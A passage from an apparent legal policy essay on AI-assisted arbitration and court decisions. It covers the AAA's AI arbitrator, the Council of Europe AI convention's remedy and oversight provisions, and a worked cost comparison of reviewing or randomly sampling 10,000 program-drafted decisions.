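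Extending the deadline would be difficult because it is set in the ICSID Convention itself, and every member state would have to ratify an amendment. A duty to disclose and keep logs could go into ICSID's arbitration rules, which two thirds of the member states can change. Member states are therefore likely to require record-keeping long before they allow more time to use the records.

### When the parties agree to a machine draft

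Parties can avoid most arguments about hidden software by agreeing to its use, as they do when they choose the AAA's AI arbitrator. The program drafts an award, and a human arbitrator finalises it. The parties check the program's summaries of their submissions before it analyses the evidence, so they can correct any omissions first.

Meliniotis doubts that this safeguard will last, because parties in a dispute rarely agree on a short version of their own case and an institution that sells speed will be tempted to shorten the step. He also thinks that the program's summary will anchor the human arbitrator, so that she sees the dispute as the program describes it. Three weeks before the launch, Bell called the practice of having humans check an AI's first draft "particularly insidious".

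These are fair criticisms of the method, but the parties accepted it to get a cheap, quick decision, and they can take large disputes elsewhere. If the human arbitrator approves the draft without reading it, the loser has a better case than LaPaglia, because the arbitrator has departed from the agreed procedure. The institution could make such a claim easy to resolve by keeping the program's draft with the final award, along with a record of what the arbitrator opened and changed.

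### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Article 14, on remedies, requires states to ensure that information about AI systems that can significantly affect human rights is documented (Council of Europe, 2024). The information must be sufficient for affected people to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" a system. States must also let them complain to a competent authority.

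The words "substantially informed" are valuable because they cover decisions that a person signed after following a program's output. But Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations do, and in keeping with its own legal system, so it does not itself require anyone to reopen a final decision.

The Council of Europe's AI convention also gives no right to human review. According to Amoroso, the first draft, in June 2022, included this right, but it was gone by July 2023. An option to deal with a human instead of a machine was gone by December. The negotiators met in private, but the United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for the final text to mention human review, without success.

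The convention would bind states and the EU but would not directly bind the Strasbourg court, the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal. It covers public authorities and private actors working for them, and leaves states some choice about how to deal with other private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those other actors, who might include arbitrators sitting in Oslo.

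The Council of Europe's AI convention does not fully bind anyone yet because it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states, since the EU is not one.

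Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It adds that signing gives governments a reputation for supporting human rights without yet requiring them to change their laws. Signing alone gives nothing to a person who wants to contest a decision.

### Ten thousand closed decisions

Article 8 of the convention also requires "oversight", which Amoroso interprets as supervision of whole systems, for example through independent audits. For a court with many similar cases, auditing closed decisions may do more good than a right to complain.

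In the earlier example, 400 of 10,000 decisions were wrong, and we now assume that each review takes 10 hours. That caseload is realistic for a national court. Bell mentions a Frankfurt court that uses an IBM program to help draft judgments in 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger cases a year.

Reviewing everything would take 100,000 hours, or about 57 people working for a year. If the court reviewed only the cases of people who apply, it would save almost all of this time but miss almost all the errors, because most wronged people do not know that anything went wrong. Suppose 20 of the 400 wronged people apply, along with 200 people whose decisions were sound. The reviews would take 2,200 hours and find at most 20 errors, and the other 380 wronged people would get nothing.

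The court could instead have independent reviewers examine a random sample of 400 decisions, which would take 4,000 hours. On average they would find 16 wrong decisions, or 4%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 2 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.019

The court would then know from this sample that it had probably made between 200 and 600 wrong decisions. Planted errors measure only how well reviewers notice mistakes.

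The sample corrects fewer errors than the applications did, but it can show which kinds of case have the most errors. Suppose that in 1,500 of the cases the program had to count a deadline from a letter sent abroad, and that it got 300 of them wrong. The sample would contain about 60 of these cases, with about 12 errors among them, compared with about 4 among the other 340 cases. The court could then review the remaining 1,440 or so cases of this kind.

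| Approach | Hours | Errors reached at most |
|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 100,000 | 400 |
| Review on application | 2,200 | 20 |
| Review a random sample of 400 | 4,000 | About 16 |
| Review the sample, then all the deadline cases | 18,400 | About 304 |

The last approach reaches about three quarters of the errors for less than a fifth of the cost of reviewing everything. It works this well only because the errors are concentrated in one type of case. If they were spread evenly, the court would have to choose between a very expensive review and leaving most errors uncorrected.

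The court should still accept individual applications, since someone who knows that the decision in her case is wrong should not have to wait for it to be sampled. The court should also decide in advance what result would lead to a wider review, such as an error rate clearly above 2%, because once it has seen a rate of 4%, it will be tempted to decide that 4% is acceptable.
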